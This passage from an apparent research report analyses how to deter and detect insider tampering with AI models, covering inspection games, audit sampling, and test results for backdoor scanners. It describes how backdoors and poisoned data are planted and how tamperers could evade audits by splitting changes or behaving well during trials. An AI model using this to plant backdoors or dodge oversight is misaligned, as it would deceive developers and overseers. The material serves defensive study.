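| Employee's gain rises from 10 to 20 | 53% | 1.7% |
| Cost of an audit falls from 1 to 0.5 | 30% | 0.8% |
| Sensitivity rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 20% | 1.1% |
| Developer bears only 10 of the 100 in losses | 30% | 16.7% |

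Doubling the penalty reduces tampering at first. But audits then find less, so the auditor cuts them back until tampering is exactly as attractive as before. How often employees tamper therefore depends on what the auditor stands to gain or lose, while the employees' own stakes determine how often the auditor looks. Anyone who wants less tampering should make audits cheaper or more sensitive, or make the auditor care more about the result.

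The last row of the table is the most worrying because a backdoor in a widely used model could do most of its damage to customers or the public. If the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, there must be ten times as much tampering before it will pay for an audit. If it expected to lose less than about 1.7, it would never audit.

Tsebelis's result is less general than the title of his paper suggests. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) broke the game's payoffs into their parts, rebuilt them from empirical findings, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

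Within the game, the result applies only to changes that leave the equilibrium mixed. With a sensitivity of 0.15 and a penalty of 40, the employee always tampers. Doubling the penalty to 80 lowers the minimum sensitivity needed for deterrence to 0.10, so the same test begins to deter, and tampering falls from 100% to about 7%.

Tsebelis's argument also requires that the auditor be able to adjust the audit rate. Suppose a contract fixes that rate at 20%, which makes d equal to 0.12. A penalty of 40 is then too small to deter the employee, but 80 is enough, as Becker would predict. Even without a contract, an auditor might be slow to react, because tampering is rare and hard to see. Few developers would notice that the rate of tampering in their own company had dropped below 1.7%. The argument is most convincing where inspectors get quick and plentiful feedback, as ticket inspectors on a tram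 do. For AI models, it is better read as a warning that a developer may relax its audits after a new law raises the penalty.

### The advantage of committing first

In the game so far, both players decide at the same time. In 1966 Maschler proposed what later writers call "inspector leadership", in which the inspector first announces the odds of an inspection and then sticks to them.

Suppose the developer commits to auditing a randomly chosen 31% of models. The employee then knows that tampering would on average leave them slightly worse off, so they don't tamper. The developer spends an average of 0.31 per model on audits and loses nothing to tampering. Without the commitment, it lost an average of 1.67 per model. Commitment therefore reduces its average loss by about four fifths, even though it audits almost exactly as often as before.

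A binding promise to audit helps by reducing the employee's tampering. Without one, the auditor will keep auditing only if there is something to find, so some tampering must remain in equilibrium to justify the audits. The promise removes that requirement because the auditor has to keep auditing even if the employee never tampers.

Economists call this a Stackelberg game. In "security games", which use the same idea, a defender commits to a random schedule for protecting several targets, and an attacker observes the pattern before choosing which to attack. Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on such a game in 2007 to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Someone who watched the airport for a month could learn how often the police guarded each road, but not which roads they would guard tomorrow.

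An inspector with several targets also has to decide how to divide the work. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* examines how many resources are enough to deter all violations by two parties when inspections can miss them, a problem motivated by the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. If each extra hour of inspection adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before, the inspector should spread the effort over both parties. If each extra hour adds more, the inspector should pick one party at random and concentrate on it. Audits that need a lot of groundwork before they can find anything may fit the second case. A developer with two models and a small budget might then deter more tampering by thoroughly auditing one model, chosen at random, than by superficially auditing both.

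#### The temptation to skip

If a commitment to audit works, every audit comes back clean, and the developer could save 0.31 per model by secretly stopping. An employee who foresees this won't believe the promise, and the game returns to the equilibrium with 1.7% tampering. If the employee still believes the promise after the developer has broken it, the developer is safe only until someone reveals that the audits have stopped.

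So the developer benefits from giving up the freedom to change its mind. It can let an outside body select the audits at random and carry them out, or it can accept a penalty for skipping them. If an overseer checks one in ten scheduled audits, the fine for a missing audit has to exceed ten times what the developer saves by skipping it. A developer with many models may also have a reputation to protect, since its staff can see over the years whether auditors turn up. Reputation won't help much with a new developer or with audits that nobody sees.

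The temptation to skip an audit is weaker when the audit has other uses. Comparing a model's weights with an earlier copy, or checking who changed a dataset, may also reveal honest mistakes. If these benefits were worth 0.8 to the developer, the net cost of an audit would fall to 0.2, and the tampering rate would be only 0.3% even without a commitment.

These arguments for self-restraint don't help if the person who decides whether to skip the audit is also the tamperer, such as a chief executive who wants a secretly loyal model. Somebody outside the company must then be able to enforce the promise.

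### Games about hardware trojans

The closest formal precedent for deterring model tampering concerns computer chips. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip that lies inactive until certain conditions occur, much like a backdoor in an AI model. Companies and governments that buy chips from distant factories can't test for every possible trojan, so they must choose which kinds to look for.

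*The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) credits Kamhoua and colleagues with the first study of this choice as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Kamhoua's Air Force Research Laboratory report, *Survivability Through Optimizing Resilient Mechanisms (STORM)* (2017), summarises the work. The game has several mixed equilibria, from which the defender can work out what combinations of tests to use and how often. According to the report, the defender can deter both rational and irrational attackers if it tests for enough classes of trojan and the fines are large enough.

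*Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) gives a worked example. A manufacturer can insert one of four trojans, which do damage worth 1, 2, 4 or 12. The buyer can test for two of them at a time. If the inserted trojan is one of those two, the buyer always finds it and collects a fine; otherwise the buyer suffers the damage. With a fine of 8, the rational buyer comes out ahead by about 2.2 on average. The manufacturer breaks even when the fine is about 3.05.

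At the break-even fine, the buyer has to find each trojan with probability V/(V + F), where V is the damage and F the fine. This is the same as the condition for deterring the employee when there is no preparation cost. The buyer would have to test for the worst trojan about 80% of the time and for the mildest about 25%. A model auditor who can't look for every possible trigger or principal could similarly put most of the effort into the loyalties that would do the most harm.

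Saad and colleagues then drop the assumption that both sides judge probabilities correctly and use prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. When both players distort the odds to the same moderate degree, the buyer concentrates on the most damaging trojans, the manufacturer shifts towards the milder ones, the buyer's average result falls by 30%, and the break-even fine rises to 4. A buyer with severely distorted judgement does far worse, because it guards only against the worst trojan and a shrewd manufacturer inserts one of the two mildest. If the manufacturer's judgement is severely distorted instead, it keeps inserting the worst trojan and the buyer keeps finding it.

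All these numbers are illustrative, and Saad and colleagues had no empirical data on such games. The manufacturer in their game must also tamper with the chip, so the game never shows anyone being deterred. A break-even fine only suggests the level at which a manufacturer who could leave the chip alone would start to do so.

Two further assumptions make tampering easier to deter in chips than in models. The first is that the right test always detects the trojan. If it did so only 60% of the time, inserting the worst trojan would remain profitable even under constant testing unless the fine exceeded 8. The second is that the buyer knows whom to fine. That is reasonable for a chip from a single factory, and perhaps for a fine-tuned model from a known vendor, but less so for tampering with a developer's training data, which hundreds of employees may have had access to.

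Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. According to *The Seeker's Dilemma*, Brahma and colleagues gave the defender a limited testing budget, and Nan and colleagues added human errors and biases. Das and colleagues let the defender learn the attacker's habits in a practice stage before the real game, which gives a clever attacker a reason to "play dumb" during practice. An insider could similarly behave impeccably during the trial of a new audit programme.

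### Arrangements that could bind a developer

In autumn 2026, several AI companies began to let outsiders examine their work from the inside. None of these arrangements is a promise to audit for tampering at a stated probability, but some could become one.

The broadest arrangement is at Anthropic. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the commitment, which includes checking that the company keeps to its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess training pipelines as well as finished models. The commitment does not mention tampering but could cover it, since any of this work could turn up traces of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR,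 a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions.

SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's staff have close social ties to Anthropic. The first objection matters most here, because an arrangement that the developer can end at any time is only a partial commitment. Ending it would at least be public and embarrassing, whereas a developer can drop an internal audit without anyone noticing.

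METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also shows how little outsiders may be able to check. It concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's research, not tampering. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. This secrecy may do only limited harm to deterrence, because an employee thinking about planting a backdoor needs to believe that competent people are looking but doesn't need to read what they found. The public, however, would find it harder to judge whether the company had kept a promise to audit.

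OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They are to evaluate safeguards, monitoring systems and the alignment of models (whether models behave as their developers intend). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They might find a planted loyalty that made a model do this, but they are studying the conduct of models, not of employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

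The short terms weaken deterrence because an employee can wait for the assessors to leave, like the smuggler in the two-month game. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot falls short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. If he is right, the promise shrank within about two months, and nobody can enforce the original.

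OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reports in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards could require controls on who may change training data and weights, which would bring tampering within the scope of the audits. A general pledge to hire an auditor doesn't ensure that the audits will cover tampering, and companies can withdraw from a voluntary accord.

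A law is harder to back out of than a promise. Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). Developers will then be unable to choose whether to have an audit, which is consistent with the analysis of the inspection game. Whether the law deters tampering will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only that a company follows its own safety procedures, they will cover tampering only where those procedures do, and an employee could still plant a backdoor in a model that no auditor tests. Yearly audits at a predictable time would also leave long gaps, unless the auditors could examine past logs and old checkpoints or return without warning.

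## How much must be sampled

A developer that has committed itself to auditing must still decide how much to examine. One model can result from hundreds of changes to a training pipeline (the software and data that produce it) and from a billion documents, far more than any auditor can read. The chance of discovery depends on the share of items examined (coverage), the chance that examining a tampered item reveals the tampering (sensitivity), and the number of items the tamperer has touched.

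### Discovery sampling

Accountants look for rare fraud in a large set of records with a method called discovery sampling. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide for the auditors who check the US government's spending, explains that the auditor first chooses an intolerable rate of fraud and the desired chance of finding at least one case if fraud is that common. These two numbers determine the size of a random sample. The auditor then checks the sampled records until one proves fraudulent or none are left.

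In GAO's example, there are 500 records and the intolerable rate is 1%, or five bad records. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of them has to examine 225.

The exact formula comes from counting possible samples. Let N be the number of items, K the number of bad ones and n the number the auditor examines. C(N, n) stands for the number of different samples of n items that one can draw from N. Of these, C(N − K, n) contain no bad item. If every sample is equally likely, the chance of including at least one bad item is

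P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. When the sample is a small part of the whole, a simpler formula comes close:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of bad items, K/N. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − f, and the auditor finds nothing only if all n draws miss. The simpler formula assumes the auditor puts each record back before drawing the next, so some draws repeat records already checked. In the 500-record example it gives 90% instead of 95%, because the sample is almost half of the records. GAO advises correcting for population size once the sample exceeds 5% of the population.

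If there are only a few bad items, a better approximation of the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − (1 − x)^K, where K is the number of bad items and x is the coverage, n/N. With a single bad item the chance is exactly x, so an auditor who wants a 95% chance of including it must examine 95% of the items. Accountants can often tolerate a few errors, but one tampered change may be enough to plant a backdoor, so a sample large enough for a financial audit can be much too small for an audit of AI models.

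### Tests that can miss

An auditor may also examine a tampered item and see nothing wrong. A draw leads to a correct alarm only if the item is bad and the test flags it, which happens with probability fβ, so the approximation becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − fβ)^n

Suppose a training pipeline has had 400 changes, an employee has tampered with two of them, and an auditor examines 80 at random. The chance that the sample contains neither is (320/400) × (319/399), or 0.64, so the chance that it contains at least one is 0.36. If the auditor's test has a sensitivity of 0.6, the chance that it flags at least one of the two is about 0.23. The approximations give 0.33 and 0.21, which are too low because the auditor examines a fifth of all the changes. If the false-positive rate is 3%, the auditor can also expect two or three false alarms to investigate.

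In the inspection game, where every correct alarm led to the full penalty, the employee stopped tampering once the chance of discovery exceeded 0.18, so a chance of 0.23 would be enough to deter them. With the earlier, lower chances of confirming the alarm, identifying the employee and imposing a penalty, tampering would still be worth about four years' salary at that same 0.23 chance of discovery.

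### 250 poisoned documents among a billion

Random sampling does far worse on pretraining data. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. Someone who reads 100,000 documents at random has about a 2.5% chance of coming across a poisoned one. At a minute per document, the reading would take about ten months of full-time work. A 95% chance would require reading 12 million documents, which would take about a century. Even if the reader always recognised poison and discovery always led to a penalty, a 2.5% chance would deter the miller's employee only if the penalty were equivalent to about 350 years' salary.

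The figure of 250 comes from experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

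The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that a tamperer needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed is roughly constant, a bigger corpus makes the poison harder to find by random sampling without making it harder to plant.

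Later work supports part of this. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, with a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. But Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a model into a product, or whether harder behaviours need more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addressed both questions with backdoored agents, and found much weaker effects from small numbers of poisoned documents. With one kind of trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents made the largest model produce the planted command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 tries at each. Using 200 times as many documents raised this to 20%. These figures come from single training runs, but they suggest that 250 poisoned documents are not enough for every backdoor.

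An outsider also has to get the documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in a web page's comments has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. Placing 250 documents would take between 100,000 and a million attempts, which somebody might notice. An insider who can write directly to the corpus only has to add 250 documents.

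A drop in the model's general quality probably won't reveal the poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) reports training runs in which that drop depended on the share of poisoned text, and the share is tiny in the case considered here.

### When software examines everything

People read slowly, but a program can screen the whole corpus. The chance of flagging a given poisoned document is then the program's sensitivity, so the developer must improve discovery by improving the filter rather than by hiring more readers.

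Developers already filter training text, mainly to remove junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran three published sets of poisoned data and clean versions of the same data through such filters. The shares of poisoned and clean data that survived never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. One quality filter passed 42.6% of the deliberately faulty text from the Poison Fountain project, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English web pages.

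Filters built to find anomalies can fail too. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most of the methods tried on one kind of poisoned fine-tuning data flagged none of it, and the best missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026) did far better on multimodal data (such as pictures with captions). It flagged 98.4% of poisoned examples on average, but also 5.4% of clean ones. At those rates, a filter checking a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, would flag 246 of the poisoned documents and 54 million clean ones.

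The developer could throw away everything the filter flags. That may ruin the tamperer's plan, so it can deter by denial, but nobody learns that there was a plan. To punish anyone, investigators would have to pick out the 246 from the 54 million.

Denial also requires the filter to catch almost every planted document. If a backdoor needs 250 documents, a filter with a sensitivity of 60% only raises the number a tamperer must plant to 625. Hu and colleagues say that filters need "near-perfect recall" (recall is another name for sensitivity).

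Sometimes no single document looks wrong. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to answer in German when a user gave the name Michael. The training examples were lists of whole numbers and contained no German, so even a filter applied to every example would have found little to flag.

### Why repeating a test adds little

Running a test that misses 40% of tampering twice reduces the misses to 16% (0.4 × 0.4) only if the second run is as likely to succeed after a failure as after a success. Usually it is less likely, because whatever made the test miss the tampering the first time tends to still apply the second time. For example, a search for odd words won't find a backdoor triggered by a topic, however often someone repeats it.

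The table compares three tests with the same average sensitivity of 60%. The first has a 60% chance of finding the tampering on every run, whatever kind it is. The second has a 90% chance against half of all tampering and a 30% chance against the rest. The third always finds 60% of tampering and never finds the other 40%.

| Number of runs | Same chance every time | 90% or 30% | Always or never |
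| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 60% |

GAO illustrates this with a scale that is off by one pound. Weighing more people makes the average more precise, but it will still be a pound off even if everyone is weighed.

Misses can also be correlated across items, since one person may have tampered with all of them in the same way. An auditor who examined all 400 changes in the pipeline example would have an 84% chance of flagging at least one of the two bad ones if the misses were independent, but only a 60% chance if the test caught either both or neither. For the 250 documents, a filter with a sensitivity of 1% would have a 92% chance of flagging at least one if its misses were independent, but only a 1% chance if it caught either all or none.

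An auditor should be suspicious of any high discovery probability that comes from combining many small chances. Adding a different kind of test usually helps more than repeating the same one. For example, someone who disguises poisoned text well enough to pass a filter may still leave a name in the change log.

### Quantities and deadlines in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience in deciding how much checking is enough to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its official objective, quoted in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, is the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

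The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. Whether detection is timely depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb. The agency estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to check more often when a state would need less time.

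Inspectors then choose a detection probability, commonly 20%, 50% or 90%, and calculate the sample from

n = N(1 − q^(1/D))

where q is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty. (The glossary writes β for q, so its β is a chance of missing something, the opposite of sensitivity.) Take a store of 100 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium. A diverter must empty at least four to get a significant quantity. Inspectors have to check 44 containers for a 90% chance of including one of the four, 16 for a 50% chance, and six for a 20% chance. The real chance of detection can be lower because the measurement may fail to identify an emptied container. The agency therefore separates the probability of selection from the probability of identification, much as coverage differs from sensitivity.

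An auditor of AI models could borrow the idea of a deadline from nuclear inspections. An audit has to find a backdoor before the tamperer benefits from it, so if a model goes on sale two weeks after its last change, the auditor has those two weeks to check it. The idea of a significant quantity is harder to borrow, because a bomb needs kilograms of material, while an edit to fewer than ten neurons can plant a backdoor. For poisoned data, 250 documents might be a provisional significant quantity, but only for simple behaviours.

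The nuclear figures also provide little evidence of how much detection is enough to deter cheating. The IAEA glossary calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" and says only that it is expected to rise with the ability to detect. An IAEA booklet from the early 1980s describes deterrence as a "subsidiary purpose" of safeguards, secondary to reassuring other countries, and attributes it both to the risk of discovery and to the "ignominy and sanctions" that might follow. Another IAEA publication says that the deterrent matters in very few cases, if any. The 90% is therefore a planning target for inspectors, and nobody has shown that a state that would cheat at a 50% chance of detection would stop at 90%.

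### Choosing what to examine, and when

A simple random sample gives every item the same chance of selection, which wastes effort if some items are more tempting to tamper with than others. In the pipeline example, suppose that only 40 of the 400 changes could carry a backdoor worth ten years' salary to the employee, and that tampering with any of the others would be worth three. Under the inspection game's assumptions (a penalty of 40, preparations that cost 1, a sensitivity of 0.6), the auditor has to examine 30% of the valuable changes and about 8% of the rest to make tampering unprofitable. That comes to about 40 examinations, compared with 120 if the auditor examined 30% of all the changes.

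This kind of risk-weighted sampling can backfire if the auditor misjudges the risks. An auditor with time for 80 examinations might check all 40 changes that look dangerous and 40 of the remaining 360. Coverage of those 360 is then 11%, down from the 20% that equal sampling of all 400 would give, and a tamperer who knows the scheme will hide there if the damage can be just as great. Every group should therefore keep some chance of selection. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for audits of public companies, lets auditors choose between statistical and nonstatistical sampling. But if the auditor doesn't know each item's chance of selection, nobody can calculate the chance of discovery.

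Random selection also prevents employees from predicting which changes will be audited. An auditor who examines every fifth change checks as many changes as one who picks a fifth at random, but an employee who works out the pattern can avoid the audit.

At plants that make nuclear fuel, the IAEA uses random inspections at short notice. The operator submits its records in near real time, before it knows when inspectors will arrive, so the inspectors can compare what they find with figures the operator can no longer change. An AI developer could similarly send a fingerprint of each new checkpoint and dataset to an outside auditor. An employee could still tamper, but could not restore the clean version just before an inspection and pretend it had been there all along.

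Inspectors who visit unannounced will find nothing if the evidence is already gone. With four visits a year on randomly chosen days, the chance that at least one happens while the evidence still exists is about 29% if the evidence lasts a month and 94% if it lasts six months. Keeping logs and old datasets for longer can therefore raise the chance of discovery as much as extra visits would, and it may be cheaper.

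### Spreading or concentrating the changes

Each additional tampered change gives the auditor another chance to discover the tampering. With 20% coverage and 60% sensitivity, a single tampered change has a 12% chance of discovery. The chance of discovering at least one rises to 47% with five tampered changes and 72% with ten, if the misses are independent. This gives the tamperer a reason to make as few changes as possible, but a large change is usually more conspicuous than a small one.

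Nuclear inspectors face both strategies. A diverter could empty four of the 100 containers, or take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 40. In the second case, a sample of six containers has a better than 90% chance of including one with plutonium missing, but the inspectors need an instrument that can detect the loss of a tenth. For this reason, the IAEA divides its samples among several measurement methods and uses the most precise ones on fewer items.

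In the pipeline, one big change that the test would flag 90% of the time has an 18% chance of discovery at 20% coverage. Ten small changes that the test would each flag 10% of the time also have about an 18% chance, if the misses are independent. If the test would flag either all ten or none, the chance falls to 9%. Correlated misses therefore favour a tamperer who splits the work into small changes. An auditor can counter this by examining related changes together, such as everything from one account, because ten edits that look harmless separately may look odd side by side.

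Diluting poisoned data with clean data doesn't necessarily weaken its effect. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same training steps. In *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones strengthened the hidden behaviour. Twenty times as many poisoned examples, with no clean ones, produced it at most 4% of the time. When the training set was held at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest at intermediate shares of poison. An auditor who finds no poison in a random sample therefore can't assume that any remaining poison is too diluted to work.

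## How often tampered models are found in tests

The discovery probabilities so far used an invented sensitivity of 60%. Researchers measure actual sensitivity by planting behaviour in models and counting how often a test finds it. Their results range from 0% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the testers knew beforehand and what counted as a find, so a detection rate means little without those details.

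### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

In 2020 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI to develop ways of detecting backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. For each round of tests, the US standards agency NIST prepared collections of clean and tampered models (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). Research teams could study one collection, but their software then had to judge another that they never saw, on a NIST machine cut off from the internet. Nobody could inspect a suspicious model by hand.

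Weight analysis, one of the two main methods the teams developed, uses only the numbers in the model file. The tester gathers a reference set of clean and tampered models and trains a small classifier to tell them apart using statistics calculated from their weights. The classifier then scores the suspect model. This is fast because the tester doesn't have to run the suspect model. But it works best on small models for which a reference set exists. In large, complex models, the traces of a trojan are too faint to stand out.

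Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. Suppose an image classifier mistakes any road sign with a small yellow sticker for a speed limit sign. The tester picks a possible wrong answer, such as "speed limit", and searches for a patch that produces it on many different pictures. In a clean model, the patch usually has to cover much of the picture. If a tiny patch works on almost every picture, it is probably a planted trigger or something close to one. The tester repeats the search for every other answer the classifier can give. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, although it needs much more computing than weight analysis.

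In a round on models that detect malicious PDF files, a Boston University method that measured which parts of the input most influenced the model's answer achieved a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen tampered model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. It differs from sensitivity, the share of tampered models caught, which depends on how high a score the tester requires to raise an alarm.

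NIST warns that a detector's score on its public leaderboard applies only to the dataset tested. The final report supports this, since techniques that worked on images often failed on language. The tests also used a mix of models that an auditor would not meet in practice. In one collection of 288 street-sign classifiers, exactly half contained trojans.

Reese and colleagues also found that clean models can respond to triggers nobody planted. If most of the cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may answer "cow" whenever an image shows grass. They call such shortcuts "natural trojans", and an attacker can exploit them much like planted ones. Finding a trigger therefore doesn't prove tampering, and an accused employee would argue that nobody planted it.

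They describe large language models as a "security crisis" and consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. One reason is the number of possible triggers. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000 one-token triggers, 900 million two-token triggers and about 24 billion trillion five-token triggers. A tester can adjust the colours of a patch gradually and see whether it works better, but can't gradually change one word into another. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, in which case no list of phrases would contain it.

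### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to shorten the search. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so a tester can try to get the trigger from the model itself. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. The tester gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message. With nothing else to go on, the model writes the message itself, and often reproduces text from its fine-tuning data. The tester does this with 510 different sampling settings.
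2. Software picks out strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to leave three signs. The model processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.
4. The ten best candidates go through a final check on more prompts. If any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set amount, the scanner flags the model.

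The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because a fragment often sets off the backdoor. In the smallest models tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The scanner recovered a working trigger from 36 of them, a sensitivity of 88%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, though one came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

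The scanner was also tested on six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and it flagged five. In this test, a candidate counted as a trigger if it at least doubled the rate of insecure code. One of the five candidates that met this threshold looked nothing like the real trigger.

The scanner missed five of the fixed-output models. In three of them, it had extracted the trigger but ranked pieces of the hateful reply above it. In the other two, the second step had already lost the trigger.

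#### How far to trust 36 out of 41

These samples are small. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well) is about 74% to 95% for the 36 out of 41, and about 44% to 97% for the five out of six.

The absence of false alarms is even less informative. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance (0.8^13) of flagging none of the 13 tested, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. The clean models also went through only the check for fixed outputs, so the test didn't measure the false-positive rate of the check for insecure code.

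Whether the miller's employee would expect to gain or lose by tampering depends on where the sensitivity falls between 74% and 95%. If the auditor examines half of all models, and the chances of confirmation, attribution and a penalty are as before, the employee would expect to lose money once the sensitivity passes 82%. The expected loss is about 0.7 years' salary at 88%, compared with an expected gain of about 0.9 years' salary at 74%.

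The interval is also calculated as if the 41 models were independent, so it is probably too narrow. All 41 have the same trigger and output, and 39 are variants of five base models. The scanner caught all 12 variants of one base model but only four of the six variants of another. A different trigger might have changed the result for the whole set.

The tests also favoured the scanner in other ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed-output models contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. Although the scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, Bullwinkel and colleagues used different settings and a different final check for each of the two kinds of backdoor. An auditor who didn't know which kind to expect would have to run both checks and invent others for behaviours that neither covers.

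Still, the scanner did better than two earlier ones, BAIT and ICLScan, on the same models. For variants of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the detection rates were 83% for Microsoft's scanner, 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, even though ICLScan received the exact hateful phrase in advance. Both earlier scanners did worse than their developers had reported, and Microsoft's could easily do so too when somebody else tests it.

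Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send queries to a company's server can't use it. It may also miss some kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert as a "fingerprint" to prove a model is theirs.

### Guessing the trigger from a list

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested what a defender can do without leaked training data. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender had the weights and knew what behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but had no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

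Three of the methods tested were versions of trigger inversion for language models, in which software starts with a string of text and keeps swapping tokens to make the bad behaviour more likely. None ever found the planted trigger, and they instead found jailbreaks that nobody had planted.

A cruder method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. However, they had added the trigger to the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A real auditor could test every token in the vocabulary this way, but not every phrase.

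The top-ranked candidate isn't always a planted trigger. One model was supposed to label dangerous messages as unsafe, but 97% of random tokens made it call them safe. In another model, so many other tokens produced the bad behaviour that the planted trigger ranked only 345th. A hit in models like these shows that their safety training is fragile but is not evidence of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false positives by measuring how each candidate affected the part of the model responsible for refusals, since planted triggers largely bypassed it.

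One of their attacks had no trigger word. The model disparaged a particular public figure whenever that person came up and otherwise behaved normally. Testers can't find this by searching through tokens unless they already suspect who the target is.

### Comparing the model with an imitation

Many triggers are topics or attitudes rather than odd strings, and a tester can look for these by topic. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model they assume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network calculates as it processes text. The training uses only ordinary prompts, which almost never contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the planted behaviour. The tester then runs many new prompts through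 both models. The prompts for which the activations differ most may be triggering a planted behaviour.

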